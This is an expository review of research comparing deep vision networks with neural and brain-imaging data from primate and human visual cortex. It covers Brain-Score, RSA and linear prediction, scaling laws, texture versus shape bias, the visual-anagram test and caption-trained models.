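Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, which tests every network on the same data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. The data stay private, so developers cannot easily tune a network to them. Brain-Score also let researchers track the link between accuracy and alignment as networks improved.

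### Later layers match later regions

The 2014 studies also found that a network's layers roughly follow the order of the visual areas, with early layers resembling early areas. The network's design alone might explain part of this match, because units in later layers receive signals from larger parts of the picture, as neurons in later areas do.

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared trained networks with copies that had random weights. They used RSA on scans of 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. In the untrained copies, every layer matched the human equivalent of IT cortex about equally well. In the trained networks, the best match came between half and three-quarters of the way through, so the correspondence depends on what the network has learned. The match usually fell sharply in the last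 layers, because training with labels pushes those layers to encode only the object's category and lose information about similarities between categories, such as how much a cat resembles a dog.

The correspondence between network depth and the visual hierarchy is clearest at the two ends. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) found that, in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the shallowest layers of vision transformers best matched V1 to V4 and the deepest best matched lateral occipitotemporal cortex. Ventral regions near the parahippocampal place area matched a broad range of layers rather than one in particular.

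Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, found the DINOv3 layer that best predicted each region across the cortex, then correlated that layer's depth with the region's distance from V1. The correlation was 0.38, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation. Distance is a crude measure of a region's place in the hierarchy, but another common measure gave a correlation of only 0.13.

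The match in timing was stronger. Later layers of the network best predicted later MEG responses, with a correlation that Raugel and colleagues give as 0.84 in one part of their paper and 0.96 in another. During training, the network came to predict early visual areas before prefrontal ones.

### Architecture and training images

If alignment comes from learning, a network's design may matter less than its training. Colin Conwell, Jacob Prince and colleagues examined this in a large 2024 study comparing networks with human brain activity. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), very different architectures achieved similar alignment, and the variety of images in training, or "visual diet", had the most consistent influence.

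Qian, Geisler and Wei, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, cite an earlier version of that work, in which networks trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects aligned much better than networks trained only on places or only on faces. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet brought no significant improvement over the standard one. The range of subjects therefore seems to matter more than the number of pictures, at least once there are over a million.

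Höfling and colleagues' results fit this. Twenty-six of the networks they tested were trained on the same 4 million pictures of indoor scenes, and these consistently scored below all the others. But these networks were also trained on unusual tasks, so the pictures may not be the only reason for their low scores.

In a cleaner test, Raugel and colleagues trained copies of one network design from scratch, each on 10 million images of a single kind: everyday human surroundings, satellite views, or cells under a microscope. Training improved alignment with the brain in all three cases, but the everyday images gave the highest scores, even in V1. Only the images differed, so they must explain the gap in scores, though it remains unclear whether this is due to their colours and textures or their subjects.

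Model size had a smaller effect. When Raugel and colleagues increased the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion, the average correlation with voxel responses rose only from 0.096 to 0.107.

Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks, ranging from AlexNet to one with 201 layers, with ImageNet error rates from 20.9% down to 4.9%. After training and fitting to brain data, all nine matched human IT cortex equally well. Depth did not predict the match (r = 0.20), although nine networks are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

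Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a possible reason why different networks get similar scores. They found that networks with very different designs and training learn many of the same dimensions. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of the most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If most of the score comes from what nearly all networks learn, the score is a poor measure of the features that set one network apart.

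### How two measures can rank networks differently

Linear prediction, which Brain-Score uses, and RSA can put the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose a brain region has two voxels. The first responds strongly to whether an object is an animal, with a response of 3 or −3, and the second responds weakly to whether it is round, with a response of 1 or −1:

| | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
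|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (curled up) | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Snake | 3, −1 | 1, −3 | 1 |
| Ball | −3, 1 | −1, 3 | −1 |
| Hammer | −3, −1 | −1, −3 | −1 |

Network A has both features, but roundness is stronger. Network B has only the animal feature. A linear regression can predict both voxels perfectly from network A by multiplying its first unit by 3 and dividing its second by 3. It can predict only the first voxel from network B, so network A scores much higher.

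RSA compares the distances between pictures without rescaling the features. The cat is close to the snake and far from the ball in the brain region, but the reverse is true in network A. The brain region's six squared distances have a correlation of −0.32 with network A's and above 0.99 with network B's, so network B scores higher on RSA.

Real networks often have what Storrs and colleagues call the right features in the wrong proportions. To find out how much this matters, they reduced each layer to 100 components and weighted the components to bring the layer's similarity matrix closer to the human one. They then tested the reweighted layers on other people and pictures. Object-recognition training had raised the explained share of the explainable variance by 57%, and reweighting raised it by 124%. Every layer of every network had fallen significantly below the noise ceiling, but after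 reweighting, five of the nine networks had at least one layer that did not.

This helps explain why studies that allow fitting tend to be more optimistic. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) used RSA to compare 14 networks with human brain scans. They concluded that the networks did not fully capture how higher visual areas represent real objects, or how any visual area represents artificial ones.

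Linear prediction and RSA both have limitations. Linear prediction is lenient, because a large enough set of features can predict a voxel even if the brain does not compute them. RSA is stricter because it also depends on the relative strength of features, but a feature's strength may be a poor guide to its importance. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others depending on how complex or how common they are. A network might therefore use the same features as the brain and still score badly on RSA.

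### Six hundred networks and eight datasets

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) is the broadest test of whether scale improves alignment. It used 620 networks that varied systematically in design, size and training. All had learned to classify labelled pictures, from training sets of 565 to 1.4 million images. Twelve well-known larger networks, including versions of CLIP and DINO, served as a check. The brain data came from three sets of electrode recordings in monkeys and five human datasets (two functional MRI, two EEG and one MEG).

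For each brain region, the team chose the best layer using training data, fitted an encoding model to it and scored the predictions by correlation, relative to the noise ceiling. They then described how the score changes with scale:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

- S is the alignment score.
- X is the amount of one resource: training images, the network's weights, or computation.
- E is the plateau, the score the curve approaches as X grows without limit.
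- A sets how far below the plateau small networks start.
- α sets how quickly the gap closes.
- 10^λ is an offset that flattens the curve when X is small and hardly matters when X is large. The team left it out where the simpler curve fitted better.

With invented values of 0.6 for E, 0.8 for A and 0.25 for α, and no offset, a network would score 0.52 if trained on 10,000 images, 0.56 on 160,000 and 0.58 on 2.56 million. Each sixteenfold increase in images halves the distance to the plateau, so the gains soon become too small to justify the extra images.

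In all eight datasets, alignment rose with more pretraining and then levelled off. Adding images helped more than adding weights. The twelve larger networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, followed the same trend. Architecture mattered mainly when training was short. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system, aligned well after very little training, while vision transformers started low but could overtake it with more training. RSA showed a similar but weaker trend.

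Gokce and colleagues then tried two ways of using brain data to raise alignment beyond the plateau. In the first, they trained networks alternately on ImageNet and on brain recordings. Alignment kept rising as they added recordings, and training on one dataset usually improved scores on others. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the right pictures lowered alignment, so the gains depended on real responses. But the gains were very small. For one vision transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The two convolutional networks benefited little.

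In the second, they left the network alone and gave the regression more pictures with recorded responses. This improved alignment more than anything else they tried. They fitted a similar curve, S = E − AF^(−α), where F is the number of pictures, and used it to estimate where each dataset would level off:

| Recordings | Score with all available data | Estimated plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey electrodes (THINGS pictures) | 0.80 | above 0.9 |
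| Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.69 | about 0.8 |
| THINGS functional MRI | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| THINGS MEG | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Second EEG dataset | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| First EEG dataset | 0.25 | 1.0 |

A plateau of 1.0 would mean that current networks could predict everything there is to predict, given enough brain data. But the estimated plateaus are highest where the scores are lowest, which suggests that these curves are too far from levelling off to show where their plateaus are. For the first EEG dataset, α is about 0.05, so halving the distance to the plateau would take 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times as many pictures.

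We also learn nothing new about the network from these gains, because its activity stays the same throughout. A score of 0.46 on one dataset and 0.69 on another may depend as much on how well researchers could fit the regression as on how brain-like the network is.

### A plateau or a decline

Linsley and colleagues are more pessimistic. On Brain-Score, networks predicted IT neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variance. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the neurons worse.

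They found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of a picture. These recordings map where in the picture each neuron responds, and the networks have to predict that map. They tested several hundred networks from a public library covering a decade of computer vision. About 30% of these matched human accuracy on ImageNet, but EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. The most accurate networks also relied on different parts of a picture from those that people pick out as important.

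Gokce and colleagues found the opposite relationship, with more accurate networks aligning better in each of 84 brain regions or groups of sensors. Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and alignment was still 0.67.

Differences between the recordings cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the eight datasets contains the same IT recordings that Linsley and colleagues took from Brain-Score. The choice of networks probably matters more. Many of the 620 networks were inaccurate because they had seen few images, so the comparison was largely between well-trained and poorly trained networks. The comparison's cut-off of 40% is also far below the turning point at 70%, so the overall correlation would still be positive if alignment rose steeply from 40% to 70% and then fell slightly.

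The methods of drawing the trend also favour different answers. With A and α positive, the curve that Gokce and colleagues fitted can rise and flatten but never turn down. It also relates alignment to the amount of training rather than to accuracy. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through only the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. If such a line starts from the highest-scoring network, it can only go down, because none of the more accurate networks scores higher. On Brain-Score, the turning point is a network whose developers aimed to improve how well it predicted neurons' responses, whereas engineers built most of the highly accurate networks for other purposes.

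The second set of recordings is better evidence for a decline in alignment, because the networks came from a general library and the test required finer predictions. Together, the two studies give good evidence of a plateau and good reason to doubt that further progress on ImageNet will produce better models of IT cortex. Whether alignment falls seems to depend on how demanding the test is.

When Linsley and colleagues trained deep networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, the networks predicted IT neurons significantly better. The researchers do not conclude that deep networks are the wrong kind of model.

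### Whether monkeys and networks confuse the same pictures

Qian and colleagues also found a decline, using a measure that ignores everything except what helps to tell two categories apart. They took the same recordings as Brain-Score, from V4 and IT cortex in two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures from eight categories. For a pair of categories, such as animals and cars, the method has four steps:

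1. Reduce the recordings, or a network layer, to 25 components.
2. Find the direction that best separates animals from cars.
3. Record each picture's position along that direction. This is its decision variable, and a low value for an animal means that it looks somewhat car-like.
4. Within each category, correlate these positions between two monkeys, or between a monkey and a network.

A high correlation means that both systems represent the same animals as car-like. Two systems can be equally accurate and still have a low correlation, because different pictures can be difficult for each.

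Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each set of neurons or units into two halves and calculated

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

where r_cross is the average correlation between halves from different observers, and r_self is the average between two halves of the same observer. If r_cross is 0.3 and r_self is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5. The results, averaged over all pairs of categories, were:

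| Comparison | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to resist deceptive changes to pictures, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections, with the monkeys | 0.24 |

The networks resembled one another about as much as the two monkeys resembled each other, so the networks share a way of separating the categories that differs from the monkeys'. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones resembled the monkeys less (r = −0.70). This correlation includes all 43, not just the best at each level of accuracy, so it avoids one objection to Linsley's trend lines.

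Qian and colleagues, however, always used the layer just before the output, while Brain-Score and Gokce and colleagues chose the layer that fitted best. Storrs and colleagues found that the last layers of labelled networks often match the brain poorly, so accurate networks might resemble the monkeys more closely in an earlier layer. The recordings also include only about 100 neurons per monkey, and the monkeys viewed the pictures passively. A computer inferred their "decisions" from the activity of these neurons, and the monkeys may never have made them.

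The choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of a training method. Training a network to resist image changes designed to fool it slightly lowered the correlation here, but a network that Gokce and colleagues trained in a similar way predicted brain responses better than the ordinary version did.

### As similar as another brain

A network's score is easier to interpret alongside the score another person's brain would get. Höfling and colleagues made this comparison with functional MRI data from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second film clips. They scored 47 networks on regions across visual cortex, using linear prediction and RSA.

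V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video without labels, scored highest overall. CLIP and a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes scored nearly as high, though they differ from V-JEPA 2 and from each other in design, training data and goal. To decide which networks were tied, the researchers repeatedly drew ten participants at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the leading network's average score. They counted a network as tied with the leader if its average fell within the middle 95% of these values. In most brain regions, several networks met this criterion.

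Ten people may be too few to separate networks that really do differ. Noisy data from one participant also lower every network's score for that person, so comparing two networks within each participant, which the test did not do, might have separated some of the ties.

To compare brains with each other, the team used one person's activity in a region to predict another person's activity in the same region. With linear prediction, the best networks matched or exceeded the resulting score in almost every region. This comparison favored the networks, because brain recordings contain noise and a network's activity does not. When the team instead used the average of the other nine people, which removes much of the noise, the score to beat was substantially higher. With RSA, the networks had not clearly reached even the one-person score.

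Höfling and colleagues then introduced a test of how a region relates to the rest of visual cortex. One person's V1 resembles another person's V1 most, nearby areas somewhat less, and face regions less still. A network layer that really resembles V1 should show the same pattern. Take these invented scores:

| | Similarity to V1 | To V4 | To a face region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
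| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Layer A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Layer B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.16 |

The two layers would tie as models of V1 in an ordinary ranking. Layer A is the better model under the new test because layer B resembles a face region even more than it resembles V1.

The brain's patterns were highly consistent from person to person and distinct for each region. Using RSA, Höfling and colleagues found that no network reached this consistency, and that the networks with the best ordinary scores often did not have the best patterns. The V-JEPA networks did especially badly. Requiring a network to do well on both tests left far fewer candidates for most regions and ruled out V-JEPA for most of them. They argue that a network that fails the pattern test can still be useful for predicting brain activity, but that its predictions are weak evidence that it works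 as the brain does.

The test is lenient in that a correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. A layer with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would pass almost perfectly, even though it resembles the face region nearly as much as it resembles V1.

It may be unfair to networks in another respect. The blurring in functional MRI, or a change in attention that affects several regions at once, could make brains resemble one another in ways that no network would reproduce, however well it modelled their computations. As an independent check, Höfling and colleagues compared the patterns with maps of the brain's physical connections from 1,065 people. The two agreed better than chance in six regions, all in early visual cortex or the dorsal stream. Agreement was not better than chance in the ventral regions most involved in recognising objects, so the patterns are least well supported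 in the regions that matter most for categories.

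## Images and models that separate texture, shape and meaning

A photograph of a cat shows fur, a cat's outline and a living animal. If a brain region and a network both respond similarly to different cats but differently to lorries, the match could come from texture, shape or meaning. Ordinary photographs rarely separate the three, so unusual pictures are more useful, such as a cushion covered in fake fur, which has only a cat's texture, or a bronze statue of a cat, which has only its shape.

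Bowers (2022) argues that deep networks may predict brain responses to photographs well while having little in common with biological vision, and that they explain almost no results from psychology. Researchers can test this with images that separate texture, shape and meaning. Golan and Kriegeskorte (2020), for example, generated images that rival networks classify differently, so people's answers count against at least one network. Researchers can also compare networks that differ in only one respect, as Raugel and colleagues did by training a single design on different kinds of image.

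### Scrambles with matched features

To separate texture from shape, a computer can keep a picture's local features and change where they are. A common method describes the picture by how often pairs of features occur at the same place. For features i and j in one layer of a network, it calculates

Gᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σₚ FᵢₚFⱼₚ

where Fᵢₚ is the activation of feature i at position p, and P is the number of positions. Suppose a fur feature has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions, and a dark-spot feature has 1, 0, 0 and 1. They coincide only at the first position, so G is 0.25. If the contents of the first and last positions trade places, the activations become 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 1, and G is still 0.25. The number records that dark spots sometimes occur in fur, but not that two of them sit above a nose.

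The computer starts with random pixels and adjusts them until these values match the photograph's. The resulting image contains the cat's fur, eyes and whiskers, but they aren't arranged to form a cat. Matching the values separately within small areas keeps the features closer to their original places.

In 2022, Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner used this kind of synthesis in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*. It let them control separately how complex the preserved features were and how far they had moved. People easily picked out a photograph of an object from scrambled versions with similar features.

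The researchers then gave the same task to "observer models", which choose the image whose representation is least like the others. They built these models from functional MRI responses in category-selective regions, a model of macaque IT cortex, and networks trained on ImageNet. None could identify the real object. An observer model can't distinguish the photograph from two scrambles if, for example, all three pairs of images have patterns that correlate at 0.6. Noise can't easily explain the failure, because the same observer models predicted how well people categorised images.

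The networks' failure is less surprising than the cortex's. The scrambles were made from a network's own features, and the late layers of such networks largely discard position, so a similar network should have trouble distinguishing the pictures. The way the scrambles were made did not guarantee that visual cortex would have the same trouble.

Some older results seem to suggest the opposite. The body area responds more weakly to rearranged stick figures, and the scene area to rearranged rooms, so both regions must be sensitive to arrangement in some form. The odd-one-out test is stricter, because a region can respond more weakly to scrambles in general and still produce patterns for two scrambles that differ from each other as much as either differs from the pattern for the photograph. The claim that category-selective cortex has "texture-like" representations is therefore best read as describing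 which differences dominate its patterns, and arrangement may still have a smaller effect on them.

### Texture in monkey neurons and scalp recordings

Functional MRI averages over so many neurons that information about arrangement might cancel out, but recordings from neurons avoid that problem. In *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Livingstone (2024) recorded from macaque IT cortex while independently varying the shape, texture and pose of objects. The neurons were reliably tuned to both shape and texture, but a decoder could identify the texture more accurately than the shape.

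Jagadeesh and Livingstone also used the neural responses to simulate choices in a matching task, where the choice was which of two objects more closely resembled a sample, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. The simulated choices consistently favoured the same texture, about as strongly as deep networks did. People usually go by shape, so Jagadeesh and Livingstone suggest that further processing, perhaps after IT cortex, produces the preference for shape in perception.

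The apparent strength of such a bias depends on the pictures. Texture will dominate in almost any system if the textures are very different and the shapes are similar, and there is no common scale for comparing differences in texture with differences in shape. Changes of pose also alter an object's outline more than its local surface pattern, which makes shape harder to match. The result fits the map that Bao and colleagues found in IT cortex with silhouettes, because both studies show that the neurons carry information about shape. It also shows that shape doesn't have the priority in the neurons' responses that it has for people.

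Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, asked whether texture explains why networks predict human brain activity at all. They recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed 200 THINGS photographs in three versions:

- the original photograph
- a scrambled version that kept the texture but no recognisable object
- the object cut out from its background

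Each picture appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time, for a total of 12,000 presentations. The team processed the same pictures with AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using five copies of each with different starting weights. For each network, they fitted its similarity matrices to those from 22 electrodes at the back of the head, then tested the fit on 15 other people and 100 other pictures.

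All five networks matched the EEG best when people looked at the textures. When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' activations for those photographs predicted the EEG only slightly better than their activations for the scrambled versions, such as a jumble of fur in place of a cat. Loke and colleagues conclude that a shared sensitivity to texture accounts for most of the networks' success.

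Their evidence supports this for fast scalp signals and for these five networks, but I would not extend the word "texture" too far.

The scrambled images were made with VGG-19 and matched features only within the receptive field of its first layer, which is three by three pixels. At that scale, mostly colour and very fine contrast survive. The cut-out condition doesn't isolate shape, because a cat cut out of its background still has the texture of its fur.

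*Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* offers another interpretation of such results. It compared networks trained with different demands for separating objects from backgrounds. Networks that categorised better predicted EEG worse, and earlier layers predicted it better than late ones. On this account, EEG mostly reflects how the brain divides up a scene and carries little information about the objects in it.

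*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues that texture generally accounts for the match between networks and the brain. It starts from the fact that networks that are better at recognising objects are not reliably better at predicting neural responses. Shared texture features would explain this, since a network could improve at recognising objects by learning features that contribute little to the match.

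*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tested a varied set of networks and found no link between their Brain-Score rankings, which reflect how well they predict the brain, and how closely their representations of texture match people's. Architecture also matters, since *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found that three vision transformers were better than a convolutional network at predicting how well people recognise textures. A network and a brain can evidently both rely on texture while representing it differently.

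### Where the shape information might be

People can tell a cat from a jumble of cat parts, so something in the brain must register how the parts are arranged. One possibility is that category-selective cortex already contains this information in a form that simple comparisons miss. In support of this, Jagadeesh and Gardner found that weighting the voxels differently for each image made the responses better at distinguishing the natural arrangement than the unweighted responses were. In the doctoral thesis *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) proposes that visual cortex supplies a large set of complex features, and that attention and the task select and combine them.

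This proposal is attractive because a stock of reusable features would let people learn new categories without building a new brain region for each. However, fitting weights separately to each image gives the analyst a lot of freedom. The weights show that the information can be read out, but not whether another brain area reads it that way.

Shape might also depend on different brain tissue from texture. Earlier work compared objects that differed only in surface texture with objects that differed only in their proportions. Texture activated part of the collateral sulcus, on the underside of the brain, while shape activated the lateral occipital complex. Two patients with visual agnosia, an inability to recognise objects by sight, had deficits that matched this division. One, DF, did well on the texture task but was at chance on shape, and the other, MS, showed the reverse. This is strong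 evidence that either ability can be impaired without the other. The shape task concerned simple proportions, however, and a region used to judge whether a block is long or square may still not represent how a cat's parts fit together.

Timing is a third possible explanation. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, used two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce whole objects. They recorded a monkey neuron's response to each picture in a set, then based the next set on the pictures that were most effective. Neurons in V1 and V4 favoured the textures. Those in the rear of IT cortex responded to both, and their preference for objects emerged later in the response.

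Averaging over the whole response could therefore make IT cortex look more devoted to texture than it is late in the response. Wang and Ponce point out that the two generators also differ in design and training, so comparing them doesn't purely compare texture with objects. They can rule out the possibility that one generator is just easier to steer, because it would then have outperformed the other in every brain area.

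These explanations are compatible. The signal that reaches IT cortex could at first carry mainly texture information, gain information about arrangement within about a tenth of a second, and still need a later area to weight shape more heavily than texture. Choosing between the explanations would require recording from several areas at once while the animal or person judges shape.

### The visual-anagram test

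Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that networks trained to recognise objects could use local edges but had no access to an object's overall shape. Researchers often test whether a network relies on shape or texture with pictures whose cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that answers "cat" has a shape bias. But this measure is relative, so a network can raise its score by getting worse at texture without getting better at shape.

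Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test without this weakness. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A diffusion model generates each pair. At every step, it estimates how to make the current arrangement more like a wolf and the rearranged version more like an elephant, then combines the two estimates so that the final patches work for both.

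A network passes a pair only if it identifies both pictures. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. Recognising fur or skin in individual patches doesn't help, since both pictures contain the same patches.

Of the 86 networks tested, the best came close to human performance and the worst showed almost no sensitivity to arrangement. The top group consisted of vision transformers trained either without labels (DINOv2) or with captions (EVA-CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which are relatives of CLIP). Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide:

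| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | No labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

Three methods known to increase shape bias, including training on pictures with altered textures, had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all the networks, shape bias and the anagram score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

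To see how DINOv2 does this, Doshi and colleagues restricted which of the picture's tiles could exchange information in a given layer. The score fell sharply when each tile could use only those within one or two steps, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers, but barely changed when each tile could use only more distant ones. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant tiles. BagNet, a network that can process only small areas, scored near chance, so the seams between patches aren't enough to find the answer.

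The 2018 conclusion no longer holds for the best networks. This also limits what the texture findings can show, because Loke and colleagues tested older designs of the kind usually trained on labels, including the design of the low-scoring ViT-B/16. DINOv2 or SigLIP2 might match the brain through shape where those networks matched it through texture. Scanning people while they view the anagrams would test this directly. If category-selective cortex gives most weight to local features, the wolf and the elephant should evoke similar patterns there, and a network that easily tells them apart should match that cortex less well than its score on photographs implies.

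### Visual and semantic dimensions

A network that recognises a cat's overall shape may still know nothing about cats beyond how they look. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the properties that people and networks rely on by giving both the same task. The human data were the odd-one-out choices behind the THINGS object dimensions. For the network, VGG-16, the team took the activations z from the layer before the output and calculated the similarity of each pair in a set of three pictures:

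sᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ = Σₖ zᵢₖzⱼₖ

In each set of three pictures, the two with the highest similarity formed a pair, and the third was the odd one out. The network made 20 million such choices among 24,102 pictures.

A computer then gave every object a value on a small number of dimensions and adjusted the values until they predicted the choices. The values could not be negative, and the method favoured solutions in which each object had few high values. This produced 68 dimensions for people, which captured 82.85% of the variance in similarity, and 70 for the network, which captured 84.03%. Both the number of dimensions and the quality of the fit suggest that the two systems are very similar.

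The dimensions differed in content between people and VGG-16. Two experts judged whether each was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), or a mixture. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while VGG-16 and four other networks had more visual and mixed ones. The imbalance was stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers. A check using a language model's representations of meaning gave a similar result, so the experts' opinions alone don't explain the difference.

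Mahner and colleagues found, by direct comparison, that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and lacked their consistency. Many had looked meaningful at first, because pictures generated to score highly on a dimension usually fitted its label. But a dimension whose top pictures all show animals can still rank other pictures by some other property.

This comparison uses human behaviour, which draws on everything a person knows. Someone who groups a cat with a goldfish because both are pets isn't relying on visual cortex alone. A network that mainly represents visual properties might therefore be a poor model of human judgement but still a reasonable model of ventral temporal cortex.

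Chen, Leys and Bracci (2023) studied objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow. Ventral visual cortex tends to group the mug with animals, whereas people know it's a mug and standard networks also treat it as an object. In EEG, the bias towards animal appearance emerged early. Chen and colleagues infer that it arises as signals first pass through the visual system, so the networks' lack of feedback connections can't be the reason they don't show it. Here the cortex follows appearance more than the networks do, but the mug resembles an animal in shape, not in texture.

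Appearance doesn't account for all of this cortex's responses. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen scanned people viewing living and non-living things matched for shape, such as a snake and a coiled rope. They measured how different two objects look by timing how quickly people could find one among copies of the other, separately for outlines and textures. After the researchers statistically removed these differences, some regions still separated living from non-living things. Search times are a better measure than a list of image statistics because they reflect how distinct objects are to human vision, but they may miss features that affect the cortex without speeding up a search.

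### Whether captions improve the match

If high-level visual cortex represents meaning, networks that learn from language should predict its responses better. In 2023, Aria Wang and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP explained up to 79% of the variance in voxel responses to new pictures, significantly more than the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels. But CLIP had also learned from several hundred times as many images, and far more varied ones. After comparing networks with more closely matched training data, Wang and colleagues concluded that language contributes to the advantage, as do the size and variety of the training set.

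*High-level visual representations in the human brain*, by Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2025), went further and used language models that had processed no images. The team fed captions of the Natural Scenes Dataset pictures to a language model and found that the resulting numbers predicted brain activity in people who had viewed the pictures. Whole captions worked better than their individual words, so the match depends on more than a list of the objects present. The researchers also trained vision networks to produce the language model's numbers from the pictures. These networks matched brain activity better than many leading networks trained on far more images.

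The main reply comes from the large comparison by Conwell, Prince and colleagues, which found that varied training images mattered most. When they held other factors constant, networks trained with captions and networks trained only to tell images apart predicted brain responses about equally well. Much of CLIP's advantage over an ImageNet network therefore probably comes from its training images. That doesn't explain the results from Doerig's networks, which were trained on fewer images than the networks they were compared with. Those results are better evidence than CLIP's that scene descriptions contain something useful for predicting responses in visual cortex.

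When a language model predicts brain responses to photographs from their captions, the information it uses need not be linguistic. A caption such as "a man surfing a large wave" also implies blue water, a horizon and a small upright figure, so the model can predict responses to visual features without access to the image. Appearance and meaning are confounded in natural photographs, and therefore in their captions too.

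In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues used language models to predict visual responses in macaques as well as people, and the predictions were accurate in both. Macaques have no language, so accurate predictions can't show that language has shaped human visual cortex. More likely, language and visual cortex both reflect which things in the world look alike and occur together. Language might still fine-tune the human visual system in ways this comparison is too coarse to detect.

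Caption training may affect how a network is organised even where it adds little to the overall score. Yang (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, found that CLIP's intermediate layers matched the order of the visual areas, while those of networks trained on labels or on outlining objects often did not. As networks grew and trained on more data, many lost this correspondence, but CLIP's improved. CLIP was also trained on different images from the other networks, so captions are only one possible cause. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would have to train networks of increasing size on the same images, with and without captions.
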